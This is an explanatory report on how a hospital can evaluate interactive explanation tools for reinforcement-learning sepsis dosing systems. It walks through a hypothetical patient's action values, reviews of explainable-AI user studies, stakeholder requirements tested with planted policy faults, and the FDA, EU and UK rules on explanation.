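# Evaluating interactive explanation tools for sequential decision-support systems before adoption

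## Sequential decision support and the tools that explain it

A sequential decision-support system is software that recommends actions at successive points in time, where each action affects later states and choices. A typical use is drug dosing in intensive care, where each dose changes the patient's blood pressure and organ function, which in turn affect what the next dose should be. It is often hard to see how such software arrives at a recommendation, so developers add explanation tools, which are interfaces that show why the system made a recommendation or how it behaves across cases. A tool is interactive if its user chooses what it explains next, by picking a case, changing an input or asking a question.

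Suppose a hospital must decide whether to adopt a dosing system for sepsis, a condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Every four hours the system recommends an amount of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. On the same screen, a doctor can see which measurements most affected the recommendation, change one to see whether the dose changes, and look up similar past patients. According to the supplier's analysis of old records, the recommended doses would save lives, and the intensive-care doctors who tried a demonstration liked the explanations. The hospital still does not know whether a doctor using the explanation tool at the bedside would catch a dangerous recommendation, or whether the people who sign the contract could use the tool to find out how the system treats the sickest patients. Answering these questions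 takes a separate evaluation, whose design starts from how such systems work.

### States, actions and values

Systems that recommend sepsis treatment often come from reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy that maximises total reward over time. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) surveys the method's use in healthcare and defines its terms. The state describes the patient at one moment, including age, vital signs and laboratory results. An action is anything the clinician might do in response, here a combination of fluid and vasopressor. The reward is a number that marks events as good or bad, and it can come soon, such as when a severity score improves, or late, such as when the patient survives. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. A trajectory is one patient's whole sequence of states, actions and outcomes.

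The action value, or Q-value, ties these together. It is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is a possible next state, and p is the probability of reaching it. V(s′) is the Q-value of the action the policy takes in that next state, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The system recommends the action with the highest Q-value, so an error in the Q-values becomes an error in the dose. The formula assumes the Markov property, which means that the present state holds everything relevant about the past. Perera and colleagues concede that real problems rarely satisfy this assumption and that records often don't capture a patient's full condition.

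A hypothetical 66-year-old woman with pneumonia arrives with a mean arterial pressure of 56 mmHg, below the 65 mmHg that doctors have traditionally aimed to exceed. The reward is +100 if she is alive after 90 days, −100 if she is not, and zero at every earlier step, with γ set to 1. An action value of +50 then means a 75 per cent chance of survival.

| Hour | State | Options and action values | Recommended | Given |
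|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pressure 56, lungs clear | Large fluid volume, no vasopressor: +50. Small volume, low-dose vasopressor: +58 | Small volume, low-dose vasopressor | Large volume, no vasopressor |
| 4 | Pressure 60, fluid on the lungs | More fluid, no vasopressor: +4. No fluid, moderate vasopressor: +20 | No fluid, moderate vasopressor | As recommended |
| 8 | Pressure 70 on the vasopressor, breathing easier | No fluid, stop vasopressor: +40. No fluid, halve vasopressor: +37 | Stop vasopressor | Halve vasopressor |

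At hour 0 the system estimates a 60 per cent chance that the large volume restores her pressure and leaves her lungs clear, a state worth +70. It estimates a 40 per cent chance that her pressure stays low and fluid collects in her lungs, a state worth +20. The large volume therefore scores 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50. The smaller volume with an early vasopressor has a 70 per cent chance of reaching the good state and a 30 per cent chance of leaving her with low pressure and clear lungs, a state worth +30, so it scores 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58. The eight-point difference amounts to four percentage points of survival.

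Her doctor prefers to give fluids first and chooses the large volume. This is defensible, since *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes the order of fluids and vasopressors as an open question. Too much fluid can end up in the lungs, while vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. Four hours later she is in the worse of the two states that the large volume could lead to, and the system has to advise on a state that its own first recommendation might never have led to. At hour 8 the system would stop the vasopressor at once, because her blood pressure is normal and the sum for stopping is slightly higher. The doctor tapers the drug instead. If she is alive in three months, any of the three decisions, or the antibiotics, may be the reason.

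### The AI Clinician

Later researchers keep returning to the AI Clinician, a system from Imperial College London. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues reported that the treatments it chose had, on average, a reliably higher value than those chosen by human clinicians. They also reported that, in a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest when the doses doctors gave matched the system's.

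*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), published five years later by members of the same team, describes how the system was built. The developers trained it on the records of 17,083 adults with sepsis in MIMIC-III, an open database of more than 60,000 intensive-care admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012. They divided each patient's record into four-hour blocks and used a clustering algorithm to sort the blocks into 750 groups of similar measurements, called states. For each state, the system has one recommendation for fluid and one for noradrenaline, the most common vasopressor. Two patients in the same state therefore get the same advice, even if they look very different at the bedside.

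Komorowski and colleagues produced the recommendations in two steps. They first computed the average return of each treatment option from what clinicians had actually prescribed, on a scale from −100 to +100. They then ran policy iteration, which repeatedly switches each state to a better-valued action until no switch improves the total return. The resulting policy has the highest expected 90-day survival according to the model. It optimises only survival, so preventing kidney damage or shortening a hospital stay counts only to the extent that it improves survival.

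In *Artificial intelligence in health care*, Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) assessed the system from the outside, as specialists in safety, critical care and philosophy. They described how it uses 48 features to recommend doses in broad bands for each four-hour window, leaving the final decision to the clinician. It has no target blood pressure. They warned that, because it ignores earlier states, it could recommend sudden changes of vasopressor dose that go against usual practice, as happens to the invented patient at hour 8. They also noted that electronic records don't capture the fluid patients lose through skin and breath, so the software may recommend more fluid when anyone at the bedside can see that the patient is waterlogged. The age of the data is another problem, since the newest of those Boston admissions is some fourteen years old and Habli and colleagues had already noted a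 move in practice away from fluids and towards vasopressors.

### Why a policy is harder to judge than a prediction

If an alarm predicts at noon which patients will develop sepsis by midnight, the hospital can count the hits and misses by the next morning, except where the alarm itself led doctors to treat patients early. Perera and colleagues distinguish between asking what will happen and asking what should be done. Patient records can be used to check a prediction because they show what happened. For a dosing decision, they show the outcome of the treatment the patient received, but not what would have happened with the alternative.

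In robotics or games, software can test an uncertain action by trying it. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026), which presents a sepsis system with built-in explanations, describes such experiments on patients as neither feasible nor ethical, so the software learns only from stored records. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) explains the drawback of this approach. Trying an action soon shows whether its estimated value was too high. Without that check, a dose can look excellent simply because doctors rarely gave it, and the error spreads to other estimates because the value of each state depends on the values of the states after it.

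Medical records also capture only some of the reasons why the sickest patients receive different treatments. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) calls this the core identification problem of the field. If those patients get the most vasopressor and die most often, the drug will look deadly, and a policy that learns from the data may withhold it from the people who need it most. Sivaraman and colleagues recount that critics found early sepsis models systematically under-treating the more severe cases. The same problem affects the finding that mortality was lowest where doctors and the AI Clinician agreed, because patients whose doctors depart from the usual dose may be unusually sick.

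Developers can estimate a new policy's performance from data that another policy produced, using statistical methods called off-policy evaluation. The mortality reductions reported in the literature for sepsis policies, such as the 1.8 per cent and the potential 8.2 per cent that Perera and colleagues list for two early systems, are estimates of this kind, based on data from patients whom the systems never treated.

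As far as the 2026 literature shows, no hospital routinely uses a reinforcement-learning system for sepsis treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues state that none of the treatment recommenders has entered practice, which they attribute to concerns about bias and a poor fit with how experts already decide. This is the judgement of researchers who work with intensive-care teams, not a census of hospitals, but the year's reviews are consistent with it. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review from May, treats most outputs of such algorithms as hypotheses and calls for prospective evaluation, with safety as an endpoint, before anyone uses them to guide resuscitation. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, from June, also calls for prospective evaluation first. In October, *Corticosteroids in septic shock* still classed the AI Clinician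 as an influential example of method.

The AI Clinician has progressed slowly. Imperial College London's news item on the original work, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, announced a plan to trial it in UK hospitals, and in 2023 Nagendran and colleagues described a prospective evaluation as under way. Researchers continue to develop new policies from retrospective data. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), from August, presents one for steroid doses with 24-hour steps. The hospital considering the contract would therefore be among the first to adopt such a system. Its own ability to judge the system matters more because it cannot ask other hospitals about their experience.

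### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppliers tend to conflate three questions in their presentations, but evidence on one does not settle the others. The first is whether the system is good, meaning that patients would do better if doctors used it. The second is whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the policy does and why. The third, which an evaluation of an explanation tool has to answer, is whether the tool helps a person tell if the system is good.

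Suppose the hospital's system has learned the fault described above and gives less vasopressor as patients get sicker. A faithful tool would let a doctor raise the lactate value (a blood marker of tissues short of oxygen) and watch the recommended dose fall. The tool would have done its job, because the doctor would now know not to trust the system with such patients. If the hospital scored the tool by how much it increased doctors' agreement with the recommendations, it would mark the tool down for this. Now suppose a display lists low blood pressure and high lactate beside every recommendation, regardless of what the policy used. Doctors would find it sensible and reassuring, but it would not help them spot the fault.

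A faithful explanation can also leave out the reasoning a doctor would want to dispute. In the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors saw five of the patient's measurements beside the AI Clinician's doses. From more than 40 measurements, the team had picked the five on which the patient was closest to the average of the assigned group. These explain why the patient was placed in that group, but not why the group should get that dose.

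The hospital hopes for appropriate reliance, where staff follow good recommendations and reject bad ones. Habli and colleagues explain why this is hard to achieve with an advisory system. The software adds little if clinicians take the time to form their own view of each case, but if they accept its advice blindly, giving them the final say doesn't protect anyone. An explanation tool is supposed to avoid both problems by letting a doctor check a recommendation with less effort than working out the dose afresh, but whether a given tool does this has to be tested.

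### How researchers have tested explanations so far

Two 2025 reviews cover user studies of explainable AI in healthcare. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) searched five databases in May 2024 and narrowed 13,860 records to 82 user studies in which a real model, rather than a person imitating one, made the predictions. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) included only studies of clinical decision support from higher-ranked journals and conferences, and found 31. Some studies appear in both reviews, so the two counts cannot be added together.

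Most of the studies are small. The larger review reported an average of 34.5 users, but a few big samples raise that figure, and 21 of its 41 purely quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer. Gambetti and colleagues found sample sizes from 3 to 116, with a median of about 16, and only nine of the 31 studies had at least 30 participants. Samples this small can reveal problems with a screen, but they are weak evidence that an explanation changed how well doctors decide.

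The choice of measures is a bigger worry than the numbers. Among the 82 studies, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues counted 33 that measured understanding, 31 that measured trust and two that measured reliance. Researchers who looked at understanding mostly asked people whether they understood; only two studies used questionnaires to find out how users thought the model worked. Only one measured whether the explanation correctly described the model's reasoning. Surveys were also the most common method in the smaller review, used in 16 of its 31 studies. In that review, Gambetti and colleagues classed clinicians' perceptions as positive in 20 studies, neutral in 11 and negative in none. These ratings should not reassure the hospital much, since a pleasant explanation of a bad policy would score just as well. Nagendran and colleagues also found no correlation between how useful doctors rated an explanation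 and whether it changed their prescriptions.

Twenty-three of the 82 studies, including some that also measured trust or understanding, measured performance by checking users' answers against the known truth. This works when the task is to say whether a scan shows a tumour, but not for the patient at hour 0, because nobody knows the right dose for her. Very few studies address cases like hers. Nearly all the models in the larger review sorted cases into classes or predicted a number. Three studies used reinforcement learning, including one on new uses for existing drugs and another on assessing rehabilitation exercises.

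The smaller review includes a think-aloud study of a sepsis treatment recommender with 24 intensive-care clinicians. The review's table lists the model as XGBoost, a method for single predictions. But Sivaraman and colleagues, some of whom ran the study, group it with research that showed clinicians the kind of treatment recommender usually built with reinforcement learning. The review's categories don't distinguish systems that predict from systems that plan.

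Much of what the hospital's tool offers is also untested. In 69 of the 82 studies, the explanations covered only individual predictions. The other 13 included something about how the model behaves across cases, which is what an adoption committee most needs to see. Eighteen studies had some interactive element, and two of those measured whether users felt in control of it. The participants also did not include everyone with a stake in the decision. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found three studies of how people who had lived with a condition dealt with explanations about it. Gambetti and colleagues count patients, hospital managers, insurers and regulators among those whose requirements a system has to meet before anyone adopts it, but they found that the evaluations in their set targeted clinicians and left patients out.

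## Deciding who must judge the system and what they need to know

The hospital considering the sepsis system could quickly list the stakeholders: intensive-care doctors and nurses, patients and their relatives, the managers who sign the contract, the supplier's developers and the regulator. The list becomes useful once the hospital works out what each of them has to decide, because people making different decisions need different things from the same tool.

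### From a list of people to requirements a tool can fail

A requirement such as "doctors should understand the recommendations" is hard to test, because almost any explanation meets it for somebody. The hospital can make it testable by starting from the decision the doctor has to make. At each four-hour step, the doctor at the bedside must accept, change or reject the recommended dose, often within a few minutes and with other patients waiting. The tool must therefore show her which facts about the patient led to the dose and whether any of them makes it unsafe.

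The hospital then needs a behaviour it can observe in a case where the evaluators already know the answer. They can create such a case with a planted fault, a defect they put into the policy to see whether users notice it. Suppose they plant the fault from the earlier example, so that the recommended vasopressor dose falls as lactate rises. The requirement could then be that a doctor with the normal training, working alone with the tool, refuses the faulty dose within three minutes and names the measurement that the system handles wrongly. Naming it matters because a doctor who distrusts all software would also refuse the dose. For the same reason, the test has to include sound recommendations, which the doctor should accept. The hospital should set the pass mark before anyone sees results, or it will be tempted to choose one that the tool has already reached.

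Applied to the whole list for the sepsis system, this gives the following table.

| Who decides | Decision | Question the tool must answer | Behaviour that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor at the bedside | Accept, change or reject the next dose | What in this patient led to the dose, and how close was the alternative? | Refuses a dose that comes from a planted fault, names the faulty input, and accepts sound doses |
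| Nurse at the bedside | Give the dose or call the doctor first | How far does this depart from the current infusion, and what should make me stop? | Calls the doctor about a dangerous jump in dose but not about routine changes |
| Patient or relative | Ask for more explanation or object to the use of the software | Who chose this dose, and what would have led to a different one? | Can say in their own words who made the decision and give one reason for it |
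| Hospital manager | Adopt, restrict or decline the system | For which patients does the policy depart from our practice, and how many past cases support it there? | Finds the group of patients that a planted fault affects, and excludes them or declines the system |
| Developer | Release, repair or retrain the policy | Which data or design choice causes this behaviour? | Traces a planted fault to its cause and predicts which recommendations a repair will change |
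| Regulator | Allow the system on the market, and for what use | Does the policy behave as the supplier claims in the patients it is for? | Spots a false claim that evaluators have put into the supplier's file |

One planted fault can be used for several rows, but it looks different in each. The doctor sees a single odd dose, while the manager has to find a pattern across hundreds of patients. A tool that explains one recommendation at a time could work well for doctors but give the manager no practical way to find the fault. The hospital can't recruit a regulator for its test, but it can give the supplier's file to an outside assessor and ask them to make the judgement a regulator would.

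The patient's row should reflect that many people with severe sepsis are confused or sedated, and that treatment can't be delayed to discuss the software. In practice, a relative often takes the patient's place, and the decision comes after the first doses, when the relative may ask what the machine is doing or object to it.

The table is a first draft. Watching care teams at work will show which decisions it leaves out, and staff can comment on it before a working tool exists. *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* describes how researchers did this with perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during surgery. They wrote realistic cases with recommendations from an imaginary AI system and explained the recommendations in different formats: a flowchart, a table of probabilities for the alternative actions, and a description of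 how the case would have to change for another action to be right. The perfusionists worked through the cases and then said in interviews what was missing. A hospital could do the same with invented sepsis patients, as long as it treats the answers as preferences, because what people ask for in an interview may not help them catch errors.

### What studies of needs have found

Interviews support giving clinicians and developers separate rows. In 2024, researchers in the Netherlands asked eight clinicians and eight AI experts what information they needed about AI decision support, and Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed the interviews. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing work, and they valued systems that gave them new insights suited to the context. The AI experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance figures. A supplier's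 engineers may therefore show mostly accuracy statistics if they have to guess what clinicians need.

The interviews suggest that the hospital should ask the two groups separately what they need, although sixteen interviews in one country can't establish the needs of its own staff. Mingels and Penders also found that clinicians experiment with AI systems and develop their own practical expertise, which is a reason to let people practise with an interactive tool before testing them on it.

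Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) studied explanation interfaces for decision support in intensive care and found that doctors and nurses needed different information, and that doctors benefited from more detail. They recommend layered designs that account for the user's role, so the table has a separate row for nurses.

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman et al., 2026) reports interviews with clinicians. Six participants said the need for an explanation depended on how complex the patient's condition or the decision was. One nurse saw less need for an explanation when software assigns a bed than when it diagnoses a pneumonia that might be another lung disease. Two participants mentioned experience, and one of them thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. Sepsis dosing is one of the more complex decisions, and a junior doctor may well be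 using the tool at night.

Rahman and colleagues also concluded that explanations matter most for initial trust and less as clinicians become familiar with a system. If a policy begins to fail after six months, perhaps because treatment habits have changed, the hospital's staff may have stopped opening the explanations by then. A test on new users would therefore overestimate how often staff open them once they know the system.

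For *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and collected 41 questionnaires. Their respondents ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as reasons to trust a system, although they consistently asked for explanations as well. That order is sensible, since a good explanation can't make up for missing evidence of benefit.

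Less is known about patients. Zhu and colleagues (2026) note how little research there has been on what patients want to know about AI-enabled devices. A news report, *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients judged explanations in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms. The patients' stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have led to a different result. In the sepsis case, a relative might be told that the patient would have received more fluid if her lungs had been clear. The study concerned diagnosis, where there is usually a right answer, and satisfaction doesn't show that anyone understood the explanation. The finding is still a reason to try counterfactual explanations with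 relatives, so the table includes a question about what would have led to a different dose.

Some of these differences between groups may come from presentation. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared two methods of explaining a prediction, with members of the public standing in for patients and medical students for practitioners. SHAP divides the prediction among all the inputs, while Occlusion-1 is simpler. Participants said they understood Occlusion-1 better and trusted it more. When the researchers took format into account, only the written version of Occlusion-1 did better than the SHAP charts, which suggests that people mainly preferred text to charts. If the hospital shows relatives a paragraph and doctors a bar chart, it won't know whether their answers differ because of the audience or the format.

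*A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth*, a paper on mobile health apps, reports that users preferred brief reasons in plain language, while developers suggested letting each user choose a short or a long version. Offering that choice is sensible, but it doesn't determine what the short version must contain. A doctor in a hurry will read only the short version, so it must include any warning that would make her stop.

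The hospital should count a pass in the patient's row of the table only if the doctors have also passed theirs, because patients rely on doctors to check the software. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports a survey of 5,330 US adults, in which 49 per cent were comfortable with AI deciding their prescriptions if a doctor could override it, but only 11 per cent were comfortable with no doctor involved. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) points out that a clinician who has already deferred to the software may present its conclusion as an independent judgement. It cites a study of mammogram readings in which wrong AI suggestions pulled radiologists towards the wrong diagnosis, whatever their experience. A relative could therefore explain the doctor's reasons perfectly, and pass the test, even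 if the doctor had checked nothing.

The hospital also cannot assume that an explanation that helps one group will help another. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes MIT research on skin disease in which both the benefits and the risks of explanations varied with the user's expertise. Results from consultants are therefore weak evidence of how explanations will affect junior doctors, and results from doctors are even weaker evidence of how they will affect relatives.

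### What intensive care demands of the tool

The table lists what each person should be able to do, but not under what conditions. Those conditions are unusually hard in intensive care, partly because there is no agreed correct dose. Testing is much easier when evaluators can recognise an error, as in air traffic control. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained software to guide one simulated aircraft across a grid of 40 by 40 nautical miles, with a circular no-fly zone of five nautical miles in radius at its centre. At each step the software could turn the aircraft five degrees left or right, or keep it on course. Entering the zone carried a penalty of 200 points and ended the attempt.

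Anyone can see whether the aircraft entered the zone, so an evaluator can run thousands of simulated flights and count the violations without an expert. The simulator also helps to check the explanation. Mehmeti and colleagues used a saliency map, which shows how sensitive the software's value estimates are to each input. In their sample flight, the zone's coordinates had the most influence while the aircraft was passing close to it. However, the zone was in the same place throughout, so the software may have learned only to avoid that spot. An evaluator could test this by moving the zone and running the flight again. Real air traffic involves many aircraft as well as weather, and a simulator can misrepresent both, but controllers agree on what counts as a conflict.

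There is no such agreement on sepsis dosing. Whether to give fluids or vasopressors first is an open question, so the hospital can't mark a doctor wrong for starting the 66-year-old woman with pneumonia on either. It can score doctors on whether they catch planted faults and doses that a panel of specialists considers dangerous, whichever treatment the specialists prefer.

For ordinary disagreements, the evaluation can check whether the doctor knows how much is at stake. The system rated stopping the woman's vasopressor at hour 8 only three points above halving it, a difference of one and a half percentage points of survival. That is much smaller than the likely error in either estimate. A screen that shows only "stop vasopressor" hides this. With a good tool, the doctor could say that the system rates the two options almost equally and that her own preference for tapering is reasonable.

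Time pressure changes how people use an explanation. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) covers a programme in which the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) tests new medical AI together with manufacturers. It describes a monitoring project that reviewed 180 reports at two hospitals and found a pattern of over-reliance on the AI at one of them. Contributing factors included fatigue, time pressure, distraction and the clinicians' level of experience. One site can't show how common the problem is, and the project did not concern sepsis dosing. Even so, the hospital evaluating the tool would learn little from a test in which rested volunteers have twenty minutes for each patient. It should set a realistic time limit, interrupt the participants and include some who are near the end of a night shift.

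The records the system uses are incomplete, and the doctor must be able to see where. Some fluid losses are never recorded, as Habli and colleagues noted, and a laboratory value may be hours old by the time the software uses it. Suppose the woman's last lactate measurement was taken before her first dose of vasopressor. An explanation could correctly list lactate as the main reason for the next dose and still mislead a doctor who assumes the value is current. The tool should show how old each measurement is and what is missing. The hospital can test this by including an outdated value and checking whether the doctor notices it and orders a new blood test before changing the dose.

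Doctors also remain accountable for the outcome. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) starts from the observation that physicians are, and feel, ethically, professionally and legally responsible for what happens to patients. Mansi and Riedl interviewed ten physicians about where they expected errors with medical AI. The Dutch clinicians studied by Mingels and Penders largely left trust and accountability to institutions, but reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with errors.

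An explanation can make a doctor's legal position worse. If the tool had a warning on its third screen and she didn't open that screen, a lawyer may later argue that she had the information. The hospital should therefore keep a record of what the tool displayed at each decision, and decide before adoption how much checking it expects from a doctor with eight patients. If nobody can do that much checking in the time available, the tool has failed, even if it contained all the information.

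When shifts change, the incoming doctor may not know how colleagues responded to earlier recommendations, a problem that rarely arises with single predictions. A patient may need vasopressors for days, and a system that works in four-hour steps makes six recommendations in 24 hours. Suppose the woman's first doctor rejects the system's opening recommendation, gives a large volume of fluid instead, and goes home at hour 6. At hour 8, a colleague sees the advice to stop the vasopressor but doesn't know about that earlier decision. A system like the AI Clinician, which ignores earlier states, wouldn't take it into account either. The tool therefore needs to show the patient's trajectory, with the recommended doses beside those the doctors gave. To test this, evaluators can hand over a case halfway through and ask the incoming doctor, before she acts, where her colleague departed from the advice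 and why.

### What the rules ask for

The hospital may not be able to rely on regulators to require this kind of evidence from suppliers, because US law excludes some decision-support software from device regulation. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how the agency interprets the four criteria for exclusion. The FDA issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January.

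The fourth criterion is the one that concerns explanation. According to the law firm Covington's commentary on the 6 January version, the software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when treating a patient. Software that fails any of the criteria can still reach the market, but as a regulated device. The criterion therefore determines which route a supplier must take rather than imposing a general duty to explain.

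Another law firm, Frier Levitt, says the FDA recommends that suppliers use the software or its labelling to state the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and, in plain language, how they developed and validated the algorithm. Covington adds that the 2026 guidance puts more emphasis on usability, on details that matter for the decision and on avoiding information overload. This comes close to what the doctor in the table needs, but a supplier could provide every item on Frier Levitt's list without having watched a doctor use the tool. The criterion concerns what the software enables a professional to review, so the hospital has to test whether doctors actually review it at a busy bedside.

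The sepsis system would probably not qualify for the exclusion anyway, because it supports urgent decisions. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion. Covington reports that the new guidance considers urgency under the fourth criterion instead, because a professional who must decide quickly may not be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently. The National Law Review notes that the FDA will also consider the level of automation, and that at least one passage of the new guidance still treats time-critical software as failing the third criterion.

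The FDA has not defined "time-critical", but Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes an FDA example in which software that predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event within 24 hours remains a regulated device. The developer of a system that recommends vasopressor doses for the next four hours would have difficulty arguing that the system's decisions are less urgent.

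Covington says the FDA also repeatedly insists that recommendations rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed literature. A policy that software has learned from old patient records isn't obviously such a source, however clearly a tool explains it. If a supplier claims that its explanations exempt a sepsis system from device regulation, the hospital should ask for the legal analysis in writing. The guidance offers little to patients because its exclusion covers only software for health professionals.

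Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, with instructions that describe each system's limits. Article 14 requires them to design systems that people can effectively oversee. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. This duty is close to the idea of appropriate reliance. Neither article prescribes an experiment with users, but a supplier would find it hard to show that people can oversee its system without observing some of them attempting to do so.

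These duties don't yet apply to a system like this one. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety legislation already covers, which would normally include medical devices. A European hospital that signs a contract at the end of 2026 could therefore use the system for more than a year and a half before Articles 13 and 14 bind its supplier. Until then, the hospital can ask for the same evidence in the contract.

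Ankolekar finds that both the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data-protection law, give patients legal grounds to seek an explanation of an AI-driven medical recommendation, but that neither specifies what a meaningful explanation requires in practice. The right in Article 86 of the AI Act may not cover the sepsis case, because it applies to uses listed in the Act's third annex, which includes emergency triage but not ordinary treatment advice. The hospital would do better to decide for itself what to tell relatives than to wait for a court ruling.

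The UK's current rules require the least. According to the MHRA's pilot report, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 do not address explainability. The technical standards mention transparency but do not specify what regulators, clinicians or patients should each expect. One of them, BS/AAMI 34971, defines explainability as presenting the important factors behind a decision in a way people can understand, with numerical weights where possible. A display that lists the same measurements beside every dose could appear to meet that definition.

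The clearest call for evidence from users comes from an online workshop that the MHRA held on 18 March 2025 with people from industry, clinical practice, regulation and research. The workshop, described in the agency's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, had no legal force. Participants wanted the agency to develop criteria for each group of users, much as the table does. They thought developers need to know how to find and fix problems, regulators need proof that a system is safe, clinicians need to see whether a suggestion fits known medical practice, and patients need an account of the decision that they can follow. They also thought explanations of a model's overall behaviour were more useful to regulators, and explanations of single outputs more relevant to clinicians.

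They also warned that too much detail can reduce confidence and too little can lead to blind trust, so they favoured a summary that users can expand. The MHRA records their view that explanation tools "need to be carefully tested with end users" to understand the risks, but says the account is not a formal policy position.

The workshop's advice needs one correction before the hospital adopts it. The table's criteria are that users refuse bad doses and accept good ones, whereas much of the workshop discussion treats trust as the benefit of explanations and fit with known practice as grounds for that trust. Fit with known practice can't show whether a policy that departs from it is an improvement or a mistake. The hospital can write the table's criteria and their pass marks into the contract.

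## Choosing an explanation tool by the questions it can answer

No single type of explanation answers every question in the hospital's table. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts their methods by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of events or the whole policy. Researchers have not agreed on a standard classification, so the hospital can group tools by the questions a user would ask: why the system recommended this action, what would change the recommendation, how the system behaves in general, and what happens next.

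### One recommendation explained four ways

At hour 4, the woman with pneumonia has a blood pressure of 60 and fluid on her lungs. The system recommends a moderate dose of vasopressor and no more fluid. Suppose her lactate is somewhat raised, at 3 mmol/L, and the evaluators have planted the fault from the earlier examples. The policy then gives less vasopressor once lactate passes 5. The fault doesn't affect her current dose, but it would if she got worse and her lactate passed that level.

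| Question | Type of explanation | What the screen shows | Would the doctor see the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | Difference in action value | Moderate vasopressor +20, more fluid +4, or 60 against 52 per cent survival | No, because both values describe her present state |
| What would change it? | Counterfactual state | With clear lungs, she would also get a small volume of fluid. With a lactate of 6, she would get half the vasopressor | Yes, but only if someone changes the lactate |
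| How does it behave in general? | Rule from a decision tree | For wet lungs and a pressure below 65: moderate dose if lactate is below 5, low dose if it is higher | Yes, if the tree includes that branch |
| What happens next? | Predicted trajectory | Pressure 70 and easier breathing by hour 8 | No, unless the prediction takes her lactate past 5 |

All four displays could be accurate at once. A doctor deciding on the next dose can use the difference in value and the counterfactual, while a manager needs the rule because it also covers other patients. Interfaces often combine several types of explanation, as AI Clinician Explorer does for sepsis recommendations, so the hospital has to check which questions each part of the screen can help users answer.

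### Why this action?

Many tools answer this with a feature-importance chart, which ranks measurements by their influence on a recommendation. In one simple version, the software replaces one measurement at a time with a typical value, recomputes the action values and records how much the gap between the options changes. Suppose the 16-point gap at hour 4 changes by 13 points when the lung finding is switched from wet to clear, and by 4 points when her lactate is set to normal. The fluid on her lungs then gets the longer bar. Users can usually choose the patient and the time step. Some tools also let them choose the typical value, which can change the ranking.

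A chart that shows only the size of each influence would hide the planted fault. Lactate would appear on it, as any doctor would expect, but the chart would not show that a higher lactate lowers the dose. The hospital should therefore ask for bars that show direction as well as size.

The action values show how much better the system rates its choice than the alternatives. A good tool lets the doctor compare that choice with the alternative she has in mind. The comparison reveals when the two ratings are close, as with the three-point difference at hour 8, but not when the system's values are inflated for doses that doctors rarely gave.

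The doctor can judge whether to trust a value by looking at the past patients behind it. Suppose the system's values were averages of past outcomes, and ten earlier patients in the woman's state had received a moderate vasopressor, of whom six survived. The average return is (6 × 100 − 4 × 100) / 10 = +20. Without one of the survivors it falls to about +11, and without two it falls to 0, which is below the +4 for more fluid, so the recommendation depends on two patients. An influential-case display finds such patients by removing records and recomputing the result. With a neural network, the software has to approximate this because retraining the network once for every patient would take too long.

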